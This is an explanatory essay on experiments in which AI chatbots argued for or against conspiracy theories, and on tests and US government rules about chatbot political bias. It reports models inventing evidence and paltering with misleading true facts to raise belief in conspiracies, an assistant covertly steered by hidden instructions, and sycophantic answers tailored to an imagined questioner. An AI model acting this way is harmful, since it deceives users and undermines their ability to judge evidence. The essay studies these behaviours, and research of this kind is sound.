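Researchers can reverse the instruction in a debunking dialogue and have the AI argue that a conspiracy theory is true, which they call bunking. If bunking changes beliefs as much as debunking does, AI persuasion helps whoever writes the instructions, whether or not they are right. If debunking works better, true claims have an advantage, and easily produced AI arguments could gradually make people's beliefs more accurate.

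### Why truth might win

One reason to expect true claims to have an advantage is that they usually have better evidence. The Apollo astronauts brought back rocks that geologists in many countries have studied, and people who think NASA staged the landings have nothing comparable. People also respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones, which may be part of why mass persuasion is difficult. AI can produce arguments for every position with almost no effort, so neither side can win just by producing more of them. The side with better arguments should then win, and that should usually be the side whose claims are true.

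This reasoning assumes that the AI sticks to real evidence, or that people notice when it doesn't. *Just the Facts* found that debunking depends on specific factual claims, but people can rarely check these during a conversation. An invented laboratory test with a date and a university's name looks just like a real one. An AI might persuade better when it can lie, because it can make up whatever evidence would be most convincing.

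### Undecided people moved both ways

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 3,996 American adults, on whether AI can persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. An earlier version of the paper, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, covered the first three.

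Participants described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and gave their reasons for partly believing and partly doubting it. The researchers kept only participants who rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 on the scale. Each of these participants then had an equal chance of talking to an AI that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. The median conversation lasted between five and ten minutes, depending on the experiment.

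The researchers chose undecided people because believers and sceptics differ in many other ways, which would have made it hard to compare bunking with debunking. The experiments therefore cannot show whether an AI could convert a firm sceptic or make a believer more committed.

The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, and the instructions allowed it to invent evidence for whichever side it argued. Participants' average belief started at 55. It rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when the AI argued against it, and the difference in size between these two changes could be due to chance. The second experiment gave the same instructions to the ordinary GPT-4o. Belief rose by 11.9 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against, so the usual safeguards made little difference.

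One participant in the second experiment rated the claim that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour at 49. After GPT-4o endorsed the claim and supplied invented evidence, the participant's rating rose to 99. Most participants' ratings changed much less.

Neither experiment included a control group that discussed an unrelated topic. This is a small weakness, because ratings near the middle of the scale have no strong tendency to drift in one direction. It matters more that the experiments assigned the AI's side at random, so participants could not infer from it whether the theory was true. They had to rely on the evidence, and they evidently could not tell well enough which evidence was real.

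Arguing for the truth may have produced large changes of mind more often than arguing for a conspiracy theory. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Part of this gap may come from the limits of the rating scale, since a rating can rise by 40 points only if it starts at 60 or below and fall by 40 only if it starts at 40 or above. The average was 55, so more ratings probably had room for a 40-point fall than for a 40-point rise.

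### The more popular AI

Participants in the first experiment liked the bunking AI better. They rated the strength of its arguments at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the debunking AI, and said it gave them more new information. They also found it more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it, but they considered the two AIs about equally unbiased.

The AI that argued for a theory may have been popular because it encouraged a suspicion the participant already half held, which may also be why sycophantic chatbots appeal to people. It may also have seemed more informative because people had already heard the official account. Either way, users' ratings would be a poor guide for a company checking whether its chatbot misleads people.

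The paper is inconsistent about which AI participants rated higher. In one sentence about all four experiments combined, it is the debunking AI. In the separate results from the first two experiments, the abstract and the discussion, it is the bunking AI, so that one sentence may have the two groups reversed.

### People who already know the answer

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why the truth had so little advantage with undecided people. Participants answered questions with one right and one wrong option, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than a scale model of the Earth the same size. They rated their confidence, then discussed some of the questions with a language model that the researchers had told to defend a particular answer.

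When the model disagreed with participants, it persuaded them 81% of the time if its answer was right and 71% of the time if it was wrong. The researchers estimated that this advantage for correct answers was about 1 percentage point among people who were 50% confident in their own answer and about 17 points among those who were 90% confident. Most of the advantage came from people who were confident in a correct answer and refused to give it up.

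The researchers excluded people who were confidently right from the conspiracy experiments, so someone who already knows a lot about vaccine safety may be harder to mislead than those experiments suggest. This extrapolates from puzzles about physics and probability, which people have little personal reason to care about.

The researchers also had people take the model's place in some conversations. Human persuaders succeeded 65% of the time when defending a right answer and 33% when defending a wrong one, compared with 78% and 63% for the model. The model's smaller gap could be due to chance, but it is also plausible that a person told to defend a wrong answer struggles to think of anything convincing, while a model can quickly write a fluent explanation with calculations. If so, the ability to notice weak arguments protects people less against an AI than against another person.

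In one experiment, people learned to distrust a bad adviser only if they were shown the right answers. The model tried to talk participants out of an answer they were confidently right about. Those who had seen the correct answers to earlier questions gave in 67% of the time if the model had always been right before and 21% if it had always been wrong. Those who hadn't seen the answers gave in 38% and 48% of the time, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. People who discuss conspiracy theories with a chatbot rarely get such clear feedback.

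### Correcting the false claims

Costello and colleagues did not want to leave participants believing things the AI had invented, so they told everyone in the bunking groups that the AI might have used false information. A second AI then read the conversation and rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The participant whose belief in chemtrails had reached 99 ended at 10.

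The correction more than reversed the average increase in belief, but it may not have undone all the harm. People who heard only the case against their theory ended with belief about 6 points lower than those who heard the case for it and then the correction. The false claims may have had a lasting effect, or the second AI may have been less persuasive because it focused on particular claims rather than the theory as a whole.

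The conditions were also unusually favourable to correction. It came within minutes, covered exactly what the person had heard, and followed an admission that the first AI had probably misled her. Outside an experiment, someone might repeat the claims for months before she met a rebuttal, and nobody would admit to having deceived her. Correcting everyone immediately was ethically sound, but it prevented the researchers from measuring how long the effect of bunking lasts without a correction.

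### An instruction to be accurate

The third experiment again used the ordinary GPT-4o, but the researchers no longer allowed it to invent evidence and told it to "always use accurate and truthful arguments". Another AI, which had web access, scored the model's factual claims for accuracy from 0 to 100. The table counts claims that scored below 40 as false.

| Experiment | Rise in belief after bunking | Fall in belief after debunking | False claims in bunking | False claims in debunking |
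|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| 2. Ordinary GPT-4o | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| 3. Ordinary GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% | 4.0% |

The instruction reduced the bunking effect by more than half but had little effect on debunking. The researchers recruited each group separately, and participants in the third experiment were about 11 years younger on average than those in the second. But if the younger group had been harder to persuade in general, debunking should have worked much less well on them too.

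The instruction reduced the average rise in belief from 11.9 to 4.6 points in two ways. In 14.8% of the bunking conversations, the model did not argue for the theory as instructed. It often began to set out accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points on average. In the remaining conversations, the model argued for the theory but less effectively. The overall average implies that belief rose by about 7.8 points in those conversations. Weaker arguments therefore account for a little over half of the reduction, and the conversations in which the model did not follow the instruction to argue for the theory account for the rest.

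A rise of nearly 8 points is still substantial for a model that mostly told the truth. The model seems to have chosen true statements that suggested a false conclusion and left out the context, much as a chatbot could alarm a parent with true but one-sided facts about vaccines. Researchers call this form of deception paltering, and it is hard to police because a fact-checker who checks each statement separately finds nothing wrong.

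The model often paltered (misled people with true statements) even when it had permission to lie. In the quarter of bunking conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second, nearly as much as in the average conversation. In the third experiment, belief rose by only 5.1 points in the equivalent quarter. The accuracy of individual claims therefore cannot fully explain why the instruction worked. The instruction may also have led the model to add context or admit doubts, which would weaken its case without changing the score of any one claim.

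The effect of an instruction to be accurate also depends on what information the model has. The AI fact-checker classified 91% of the participants' theories as false and 2% as true, so the experiments mainly show that the instruction hinders arguments for false theories. The instruction could also hinder an argument for a real conspiracy that nobody has documented yet.

### Newer models and a refusal to argue

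The fourth experiment tested four of the most advanced models available at the time with 1,272 new participants. The researchers told all four models they could invent evidence and left the companies' safeguards in place.

| Model told to argue for the theory | Conversations in which it did so | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
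| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to argue for a conspiracy theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and declined the task in another 15.6%. The participants it was told to persuade ended up believing their theory less. A company can therefore build a capable model that mostly won't promote conspiracy theories, though this experiment doesn't show what OpenAI did differently. One company's safeguards give limited protection, since someone who wants to promote a theory can use another company's model.

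The other three models changed belief more than GPT-4o did, both when arguing for a conspiracy theory and when arguing against one. When they argued against a theory, belief fell by 17.1 points with Claude, 18.5 with Grok and 25.3 with Gemini. They also wrote about twice as much per conversation as GPT-4o, which may partly explain the difference.

Claude raised belief at least as much as Grok and Gemini, though the share of its claims that were false was about half as large. So making more false claims doesn't seem to make an AI more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested this more directly by telling a model to use fabricated information on political issues, which did not make it significantly more persuasive. The test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But in the same research,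 the most persuasive combinations of model and instructions were less accurate than average, with 29.7% of their checkable claims inaccurate compared with 16.0%. They also made more of these claims, 22.1 per conversation compared with an average of 5.6. Inaccuracy may be a by-product of pushing a model to make as many factual claims as possible.

Costello and colleagues pooled the four experiments and found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, whether it argued for or against a conspiracy theory, while people who used AI often were harder to persuade. Political views, religiosity and age made no reliable difference. Greater trust in AI would therefore make people more open to debunking but also easier for a dishonest chatbot to mislead.

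### What people would post

The fourth experiment also asked participants to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share each one. None of the posts went online. Debunking had a clear advantage here. It reduced the share of people who would post in support of their theory by 23.9 percentage points and increased the share who would post against it by 22.2 points.

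Bunking barely changed what people would post, even when it changed what they believed. The share who would post in support of their theory rose by 8.8 percentage points after conversations with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and about 4 with Gemini, but each increase could be due to chance. Among conversations in which the AI argued its assigned side, debunking shifted posts about three times as much as bunking did.

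The researchers suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. Someone an AI has just persuaded that a plot may be real might therefore keep it to herself, and someone with new doubts has an extra reason not to post. In support of this, debunking still had the advantage among people whose private belief had not moved towards the AI's position.

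If reputation explains the advantage, the advantage could shrink or reverse in a distrustful community. A member of a QAnon board gains approval by posting a new argument for the theory and risks losing friends by posting against it. The experiment did not test this, because its participants were undecided people imagining a post on an unnamed platform.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In the bunking experiments, researchers instructed an AI to persuade people and had them discuss a theory with it. A company that wanted to spread a belief through an ordinary assistant would have to wait for users to bring up the subject, or keep raising it and risk exposure. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested the less conspicuous method on an economic policy, universal basic income, under which the government pays everyone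 a regular sum.

Researchers built an assistant with web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups' assistant had no such instruction. At the end, people in one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

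The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, while the one open conversation moved it by 21. These are changes in the share of people who supported the policy, so they are not comparable with points on the belief scale. The 1-point shift could be due to chance, though a more sensitive measure based on three questions showed a small effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

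The effect was weak partly because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the covert assistant had had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home screen, but 40% still never encountered a mention. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 for the open assistant. More exposure did not seem to strengthen the effect. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

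Users of the covertly persuasive assistant were slightly more likely than users of the ordinary one to call it biased and to say it was trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or continue using it, although they sent about as many messages during the experiment. They may have been more alert than people using an assistant in daily life, since they knew they were in a study and might see persuasive information. A bolder attempt would be easier to notice, as in May 2025, when Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball.

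A hidden instruction worked better when people discussed the subject at length. Earlier in the study, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which had a hidden instruction to present the subject either favourably or in a balanced way. The favourable version shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations compared with the balanced one, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

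The covert assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and this scarcity of openings limited its effect. People who distrust official science may bring up the subject themselves. A parent who asks a chatbot whether a vaccine is safe gives it an opening with her first message, so the same limit would offer her little protection, and she would probably read a full answer rather than a passing remark. Nobody has run the eight-week experiment on vaccines or with people who doubt them, so the size of the effect on her is unknown.

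## The charge that mainstream assistants are biased

In *As AI Starts to Monopolize Online Searches*, Joseph Mercola (2023) warned that "state-endorsed propaganda can become the only information available to people". Mercola, an osteopathic physician, is one of the best-known figures in alternative medicine and a longtime critic of vaccines. He argued that because a chatbot gives one answer where a search engine gives many, whoever controls the chatbot has great power over what people believe.

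Robert Malone, whose Dissident Voice article described an mRNA vaccine question that Grok refused and ChatGPT answered, complains that chatbots resort to moralising or to "citing mainstream media over all other sources". He also suspects them of routinely lying about health. As evidence he cites a 2025 study in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, in which researchers instructed five models to give false answers to health questions. The models did so in 88 of 100 answers, some of which linked vaccines to autism. Four models gave false answers every time, and Claude did so in 8 of 20 answers. The study shows that an operator can make a chatbot give false health information, which is a different problem from the routine lying Malone suspects.

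Conservatives more often call chatbots "woke", a word they use for progressive views on race, sex and gender that they think have gone too far. In July 2025, Trump said, "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

Many people complain both that chatbots are woke and that they repeat the official line on vaccines, but the two complaints no longer describe the same bias now that Kennedy is health secretary. A chatbot that always repeated the official line would now be following an administration that objects to woke chatbots.

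### Four things people call bias

A model makes one-sided errors if its factual mistakes mostly favour the same side. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) asked models to classify news articles by their politics. The models often labelled neutral articles left-leaning, and they recognised 19.2% of "Far Left" content but 2.0% of "Far Right" content. A model with this fault could still write equally good speeches for both parties and withhold political opinions, and people would not notice the fault from reading the speeches.

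A list of mistakes does not prove political bias. *Artificial Ignorance*, which the conservative website HotAir featured in August 2026, accuses ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude of political falsehoods on subjects including child hunger. To show that the errors are one-sided, a tester would have to look just as hard for errors that please conservatives.

Unequal treatment means helping more with one side's request than with an equivalent request from the other side. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, the executive order that Trump signed in July 2025, gives the example of a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made such images of people of other races. A model can do this without saying anything false or expressing an opinion. A user who makes only one of the two requests has nothing to compare the result with.

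A model that calls the death penalty wrong takes a side on a question of value. It may still describe the research on deterrence correctly and write an equally good speech for each side. If it also favours school vouchers, readers who see both answers may not think it leans left or right.

Readers can also perceive a slant in an answer that has none of these faults. Some Republicans will think a chatbot is left-wing if it says Joe Biden won the 2020 election, even though this is true and everyone gets the same answer. Perceived slant still matters, because people warned that ChatGPT favoured the other party were harder to persuade.

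These distinctions clarify the charge of medical censorship. The refusal in Malone's example would be unequal treatment if Grok answered a similar technical question about the benefits of mRNA vaccines, but he did not report asking one. A chatbot that tells a parent vaccines do not cause autism has withheld nothing from her, so she can object only that the answer is wrong or that the chatbot has no good grounds for it.

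### What the tests find

In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall measured how politically slanted Americans perceive AI models to be. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. Without seeing the models' names, 10,007 Americans compared the answers in pairs, making 180,126 evaluations. On 18 of the 30 questions, they thought nearly all the models leaned left, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) adds that Democrats and Republicans agreed about the direction of the slant. Both saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted.

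The study's most convincing finding is that Democrats agreed with Republicans that the answers were slanted towards Democrats, which would be unlikely if people just called any answer they disliked biased. Most of the questions concerned trade-offs between values, so few readers could have mistaken a plain fact for a slant. The study is therefore good evidence that models took sides on values, but provides little evidence about whether they got facts wrong. Telling the models to be neutral noticeably reduced the perceived slant, especially among Republicans, so much of it seems to come from how models answer by default.

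In June 2026, The Washington Post adapted these questions for newer models and sorted the answers by whether they gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reports that ChatGPT's model gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly every question and only right-leaning ones once. Gemini gave both sides more than 90% of the time. Even Grok cited left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones on average. Wulfsohn (2026), in *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds*, puts ChatGPT's left-leaning share at 80%, which is lower than Schaul's description suggests. 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, puts the number of topics at about 29 and reports that Claude Opus 4.8 gave only the left-leaning side 43% of the time, both sides 47% of the time and never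 only the right-leaning side.

The companies' own evaluations look much better. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic had five versions, from an angry liberal one to an angry conservative one. Another OpenAI model graded the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased) on five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
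- amplifying the user's political language
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several are legitimate
- refusing political questions without good reason

The older models GPT-4o and o3 scored 0.107 and 0.138 for bias, and GPT-5 scored about 30% lower. Neutral questions produced little bias, but angry ones produced more, with a larger effect from liberal questions than from conservative ones.

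OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's responses show any sign of political bias. But most people ask ChatGPT about things like recipes and code, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If, hypothetically, 1% of responses concerned politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. OpenAI chose both the standard of objectivity and the grader.

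Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested six models for unequal treatment using 1,350 pairs of mirrored requests, such as requests for essays supporting the Democrats' and the Republicans' health policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether each pair of replies showed similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, two Claude models on 95% and 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Meta's Llama 4 on 66%.

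Anthropic used its own model to grade its rivals, which invites suspicion, but it also checked the grades against another model's. GPT-5 agreed with Claude's judgement of even-handedness 92% of the time, whereas human raters in a similar exercise agreed with one another 85% of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that the two models sometimes disagreed because GPT-5 passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. A more serious problem is that Anthropic tested Claude with its system prompt, which includes instructions to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one.

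Both companies also had a commercial reason to publish good results. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic was advertising its neutrality as the administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI".

| Test | What it measures | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025 | Slant as readers see it | Most slanted | Most neutral | Not reported separately here | Not reported separately here |
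| Anthropic, November 2025 | Equal treatment of mirrored requests | 89% | 97% | 94–95% | 96% |
| Washington Post, June 2026 | Which side's arguments appear | Left only, about 80% | Both sides, over 90% | Left only, 43%; both, 47% | More left than right on average |

All three tests found Google's models more neutral than OpenAI's, although they measured different things and used different versions of the models. Claude's results show why the kind of bias tested matters. A model can argue either side equally well when asked to, as Anthropic's test requires, and still choose left-leaning arguments when asked an open question, as in the Post's test.

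Claude's reported score has since risen. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave three newer Claude models 99% in October 2026, before the midterm elections. The Stochastic Parrot, a website run by AI, tested two of these models on its own 36 pairs of mirrored prompts, using a grader from another company. The grader judged the models even-handed on 34 to 36 pairs. A result of 34 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate from about 81% to 99%, so the test neither confirms Anthropic's figure nor casts much doubt on it.

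### Why questionnaires give different results

The best-known evidence that chatbots lean left comes from political questionnaires designed for people. In 2024, the researcher David Rozado gave 11 of these questionnaires to 24 conversational models, and most scored left of centre on most of the tests. The tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but they can differ from real conversation in several ways.

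Questionnaires that test assistants for bias usually force the model to choose an answer. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), which lists Rozado's work among tests of this type, points out that a model might tell a real user that it has no opinion. On a questionnaire it has to pick an option, which the researcher records as a preference. A single question also can't show whether the model gradually concedes when a user argues for several turns.

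Small changes to a test of political bias can change the result. Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave models 300 versions of the Political Compass, a popular online quiz, varying features such as the language, the instructions and the order of the options. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but their positions depended heavily on the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format. The smallest models landed near the centre, apparently because their answers were too inconsistent to show any political position.

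Questionnaires also tend to ask about principles, while users often ask about particular policies. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) asked nine leading models to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums in the country's four national languages. Models that leaned left on questionnaires voted most like the centrist parties. Two of them voted no on 83–94% of the proposals, whether progressive or conservative, so their votes seemed to reflect a bias against change more than a bias against either side. Swiss referendums may not resemble American arguments about abortion or guns, and a model that votes like a centrist in the referendums might well lean left in those arguments.

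The model may also adjust its answers to the questioner's apparent identity. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave three political questionnaires to six models. They then took the 500 survey questions that most divided Democrats and Republicans and added only a sentence about who was asking.

| Who is asking | Questions on which the model's answers were closer to Democrats' |
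|---|---|
| No information | 70–77% |
| A university researcher testing AI | Within 5 points of the same |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models who the questioner was likely to be, without giving them any information about that person, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. When asked which answer this person wanted to hear, the models picked the option Democrats favoured 75% of the time. The researchers conclude that the models do lean left under the usual test conditions, but that this is partly sycophancy towards an imagined academic.

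The models moved much further for the Republican than for the Democrat, which fits this explanation. However, models that start on the left have less room to move left. The models were also asked for their view "as a conservative Republican", and they might have responded by playing the part. Whatever the reason, a conservative whose politics are obvious from the conversation may get quite different answers from the ones researchers record.

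### Whether captured sources make a chatbot's verdict worthless

Mercola's worry about propaganda suggests a more fundamental objection than political slant. The objection is that models learn from mainstream text, which governments and companies control, so the text would contradict certain claims even if they were true. If so, a chatbot calling an unorthodox medical claim false is no evidence against the claim.

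The premise about training is largely right. The training data also includes vaccine opponents' writing, but mainstream text outweighs it, and companies' rules favour the medical consensus. To some extent, a capable model also compares the quality of the evidence instead of just counting opinions, but an outsider would find it hard to tell how much a given answer depends on this.

The premise about evidence is correct. Vaccine opponents are entitled to use the same reasoning that shows ChatGPT's list of General Flynn's motives to be nearly worthless.

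The argument therefore depends on how completely the sources are captured. Some capture is well documented, as when tobacco companies spent decades paying for research that cast doubt on the harm of smoking. But medical journals also published the studies that linked smoking to cancer, a news agency exposed the Tuskegee syphilis study, and official safety monitoring caught the problem with the 1999 rotavirus vaccine. Mainstream sources that sometimes report harm are only partly captured, so their denials of harm are still partly informative.

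An example with invented numbers shows how much the degree of capture matters. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that a vaccine causes a particular harm. Suppose also that if the harm is not real, mainstream sources will deny it 98% of the time.

| Chance that mainstream sources would deny the harm if it were real | Her confidence in the harm after they deny it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 34% |
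| 90% | 48% |
| 98% | 50% |

The denial is worthless as evidence only in the last row. Even if she has a very low opinion of the sources and thinks they would hide a real harm half the time, the denial should lower her confidence from 50% to 34%.

A claim of capture also has to cover every source that could have revealed the harm. Institutions in different countries have different funders, governments and reputations to protect, so their agreement is harder to explain by the capture of any one of them. Someone who distrusts medicine may reply that drug companies operate everywhere, which is a reason to check who paid for each study. But if she treats every unwelcome result as proof of capture, no study could count against her belief, and she has no better reason to trust the studies that support it.

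Even if the chatbot's verdict were worthless, the evidence it cites might still be useful. The alternative journalist James Corbett makes this point in his interview with Mercola, saying that it doesn't matter who conveys a piece of information because "the important part is the information". By that standard, readers should follow the chatbot's references and judge the studies themselves. They should also be as suspicious of people who sell alternative remedies, and of chatbots promoted by their makers as a correction to mainstream bias, as they are of mainstream assistants.

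### Autism and the origin of COVID-19

A balanced answer on whether vaccines cause autism would mislead. A Danish study published in 2019 followed 657,461 children and found no more autism among those who had received the MMR vaccine than among those who had not. Japan stopped using its MMR vaccine in 1993 because of a side effect unrelated to autism, and autism diagnoses in Yokohama kept rising among children born after the withdrawal. Officials who had just abandoned the vaccine had little reason to protect its reputation, and the trend would have looked very different if the vaccine had been causing much of the autism.

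A chatbot that gave both sides equal space, as the balanced news chatbot did with climate change, would leave out the most important fact, that researchers looked for the harm with methods that could have detected it. No study can rule out a tiny effect, and a good answer can say so.

The origin of COVID-19 is a much better example for critics of mainstream sources. In February 2020, a statement by a group of scientists in *The Lancet* condemned suggestions that the virus did not have a natural origin as conspiracy theories. Its organiser, Peter Daszak, ran a body that had funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory under suspicion. The journal did not publish a fuller account of his interests until June 2021. Until May 2021, Facebook removed posts claiming that the virus was man-made. That month, 18 scientists argued in *Science* that both a laboratory accident and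 natural spread from animals remained possible, and President Biden ordered an intelligence review.

A chatbot trained only on text from 2020 would probably have called the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory debunked. Its sources had expressed more certainty than the evidence justified, and one influential source had an undisclosed interest in the answer. The argument that a chatbot's sources are captured would have been a good reason to doubt that verdict.

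It would not have been a good reason to believe that the virus came from a laboratory. By early 2025, the FBI, the Energy Department and the CIA favoured a laboratory origin, two of them with low confidence, while other American intelligence agencies favoured a natural one. In June 2025, an expert group convened by the World Health Organization judged that the available evidence suggested the virus came from animals. The group could not rule out a laboratory accident, partly because China had not supplied the data the group had requested.

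Even in 2020, a careful reader could have told the two cases apart by checking the evidence for each denial. The denial about autism rested on large studies in several countries. For COVID-19, nobody had found an infected animal from which the virus had spread, and independent investigators had not examined the laboratory's records. A chatbot that described this evidence would have given a firm answer about autism and an uncertain one about the virus, without having to trust official sources in one case and distrust them in the other.

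A chatbot that deferred to official sources could now be led astray in the opposite direction, toward unorthodox claims. In April 2025, the White House replaced the government's COVID-19 information site with a page presenting a laboratory leak as the virus's true origin. The CDC's rewritten page on autism poses the same problem. People who worry that governments can control information have a point, but governments can promote unorthodox claims as well as suppress them.

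### The order against "woke AI"

Trump's order of 23 July 2025 requires the language models that federal agencies buy to follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". The order's definition of DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) covers concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

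The neutrality principle forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. It would not obviously cover a lean that a model picked up by accident from its training text, which may be the source of much of the slant in the tests. A company can meet its duty of transparency by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results. If a model fails to comply and the agency ends the contract, the company must pay for the model's removal.

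Supporters argue that the government should not spend public money on models that put an ideology ahead of accuracy. The order cites real failures, including an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. It also acknowledges that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market.

Critics mostly object that nobody has defined ideological bias. Andrew Hall, who helped measure perceived slant, writes in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration has not explained how to measure such bias "or how to avoid sliding into government censorship". The order also names only progressive ideas as examples of dogma, which makes it harder to defend as neutral.

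In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey treated the ranking as possibly deceiving consumers. But such a ranking depends on how one weighs the presidents' words and actions, so it is closer to taking sides on values than to a factual error.

In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, issued guidance on the federal order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Agencies must ask sellers for basic documents about the model and a way for users to report biased answers. They may also ask for system prompts, details of safety filters and the results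 of bias tests, including paired-prompt tests like Anthropic's. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it. Hickok (2026), in Lawfare, criticises the guidance for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, then tried to turn the principles into a standard contract clause. It published a first draft on 6 March 2026, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to a later draft. According to 商傳媒, a trade group that represents Microsoft and OpenAI argued that language models produce probable answers, so no company can promise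 perfect accuracy. The group asked the GSA to require only commercially reasonable efforts.

The GSA largely gave way. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final clause drops the ban on partisan judgments and most mentions of "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to build models that put accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and the models must acknowledge uncertainty. But the government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and stop using it at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), and a formal rulemaking is to follow.

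*‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports mixed reactions to the changes. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer at George Washington University, welcomes them as a sign of "how unworkable this requirement is". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, agrees that the government should test models for bias but worries that officials could call any content they dislike ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the shorter clause reduces the room for political abuse but does not eliminate it.

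The Pentagon then issued its own guidance on 20 October. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that the guidance gives purchasing staff template wording they can adapt to the risk of each contract, although complying with the White House's directives is mandatory.

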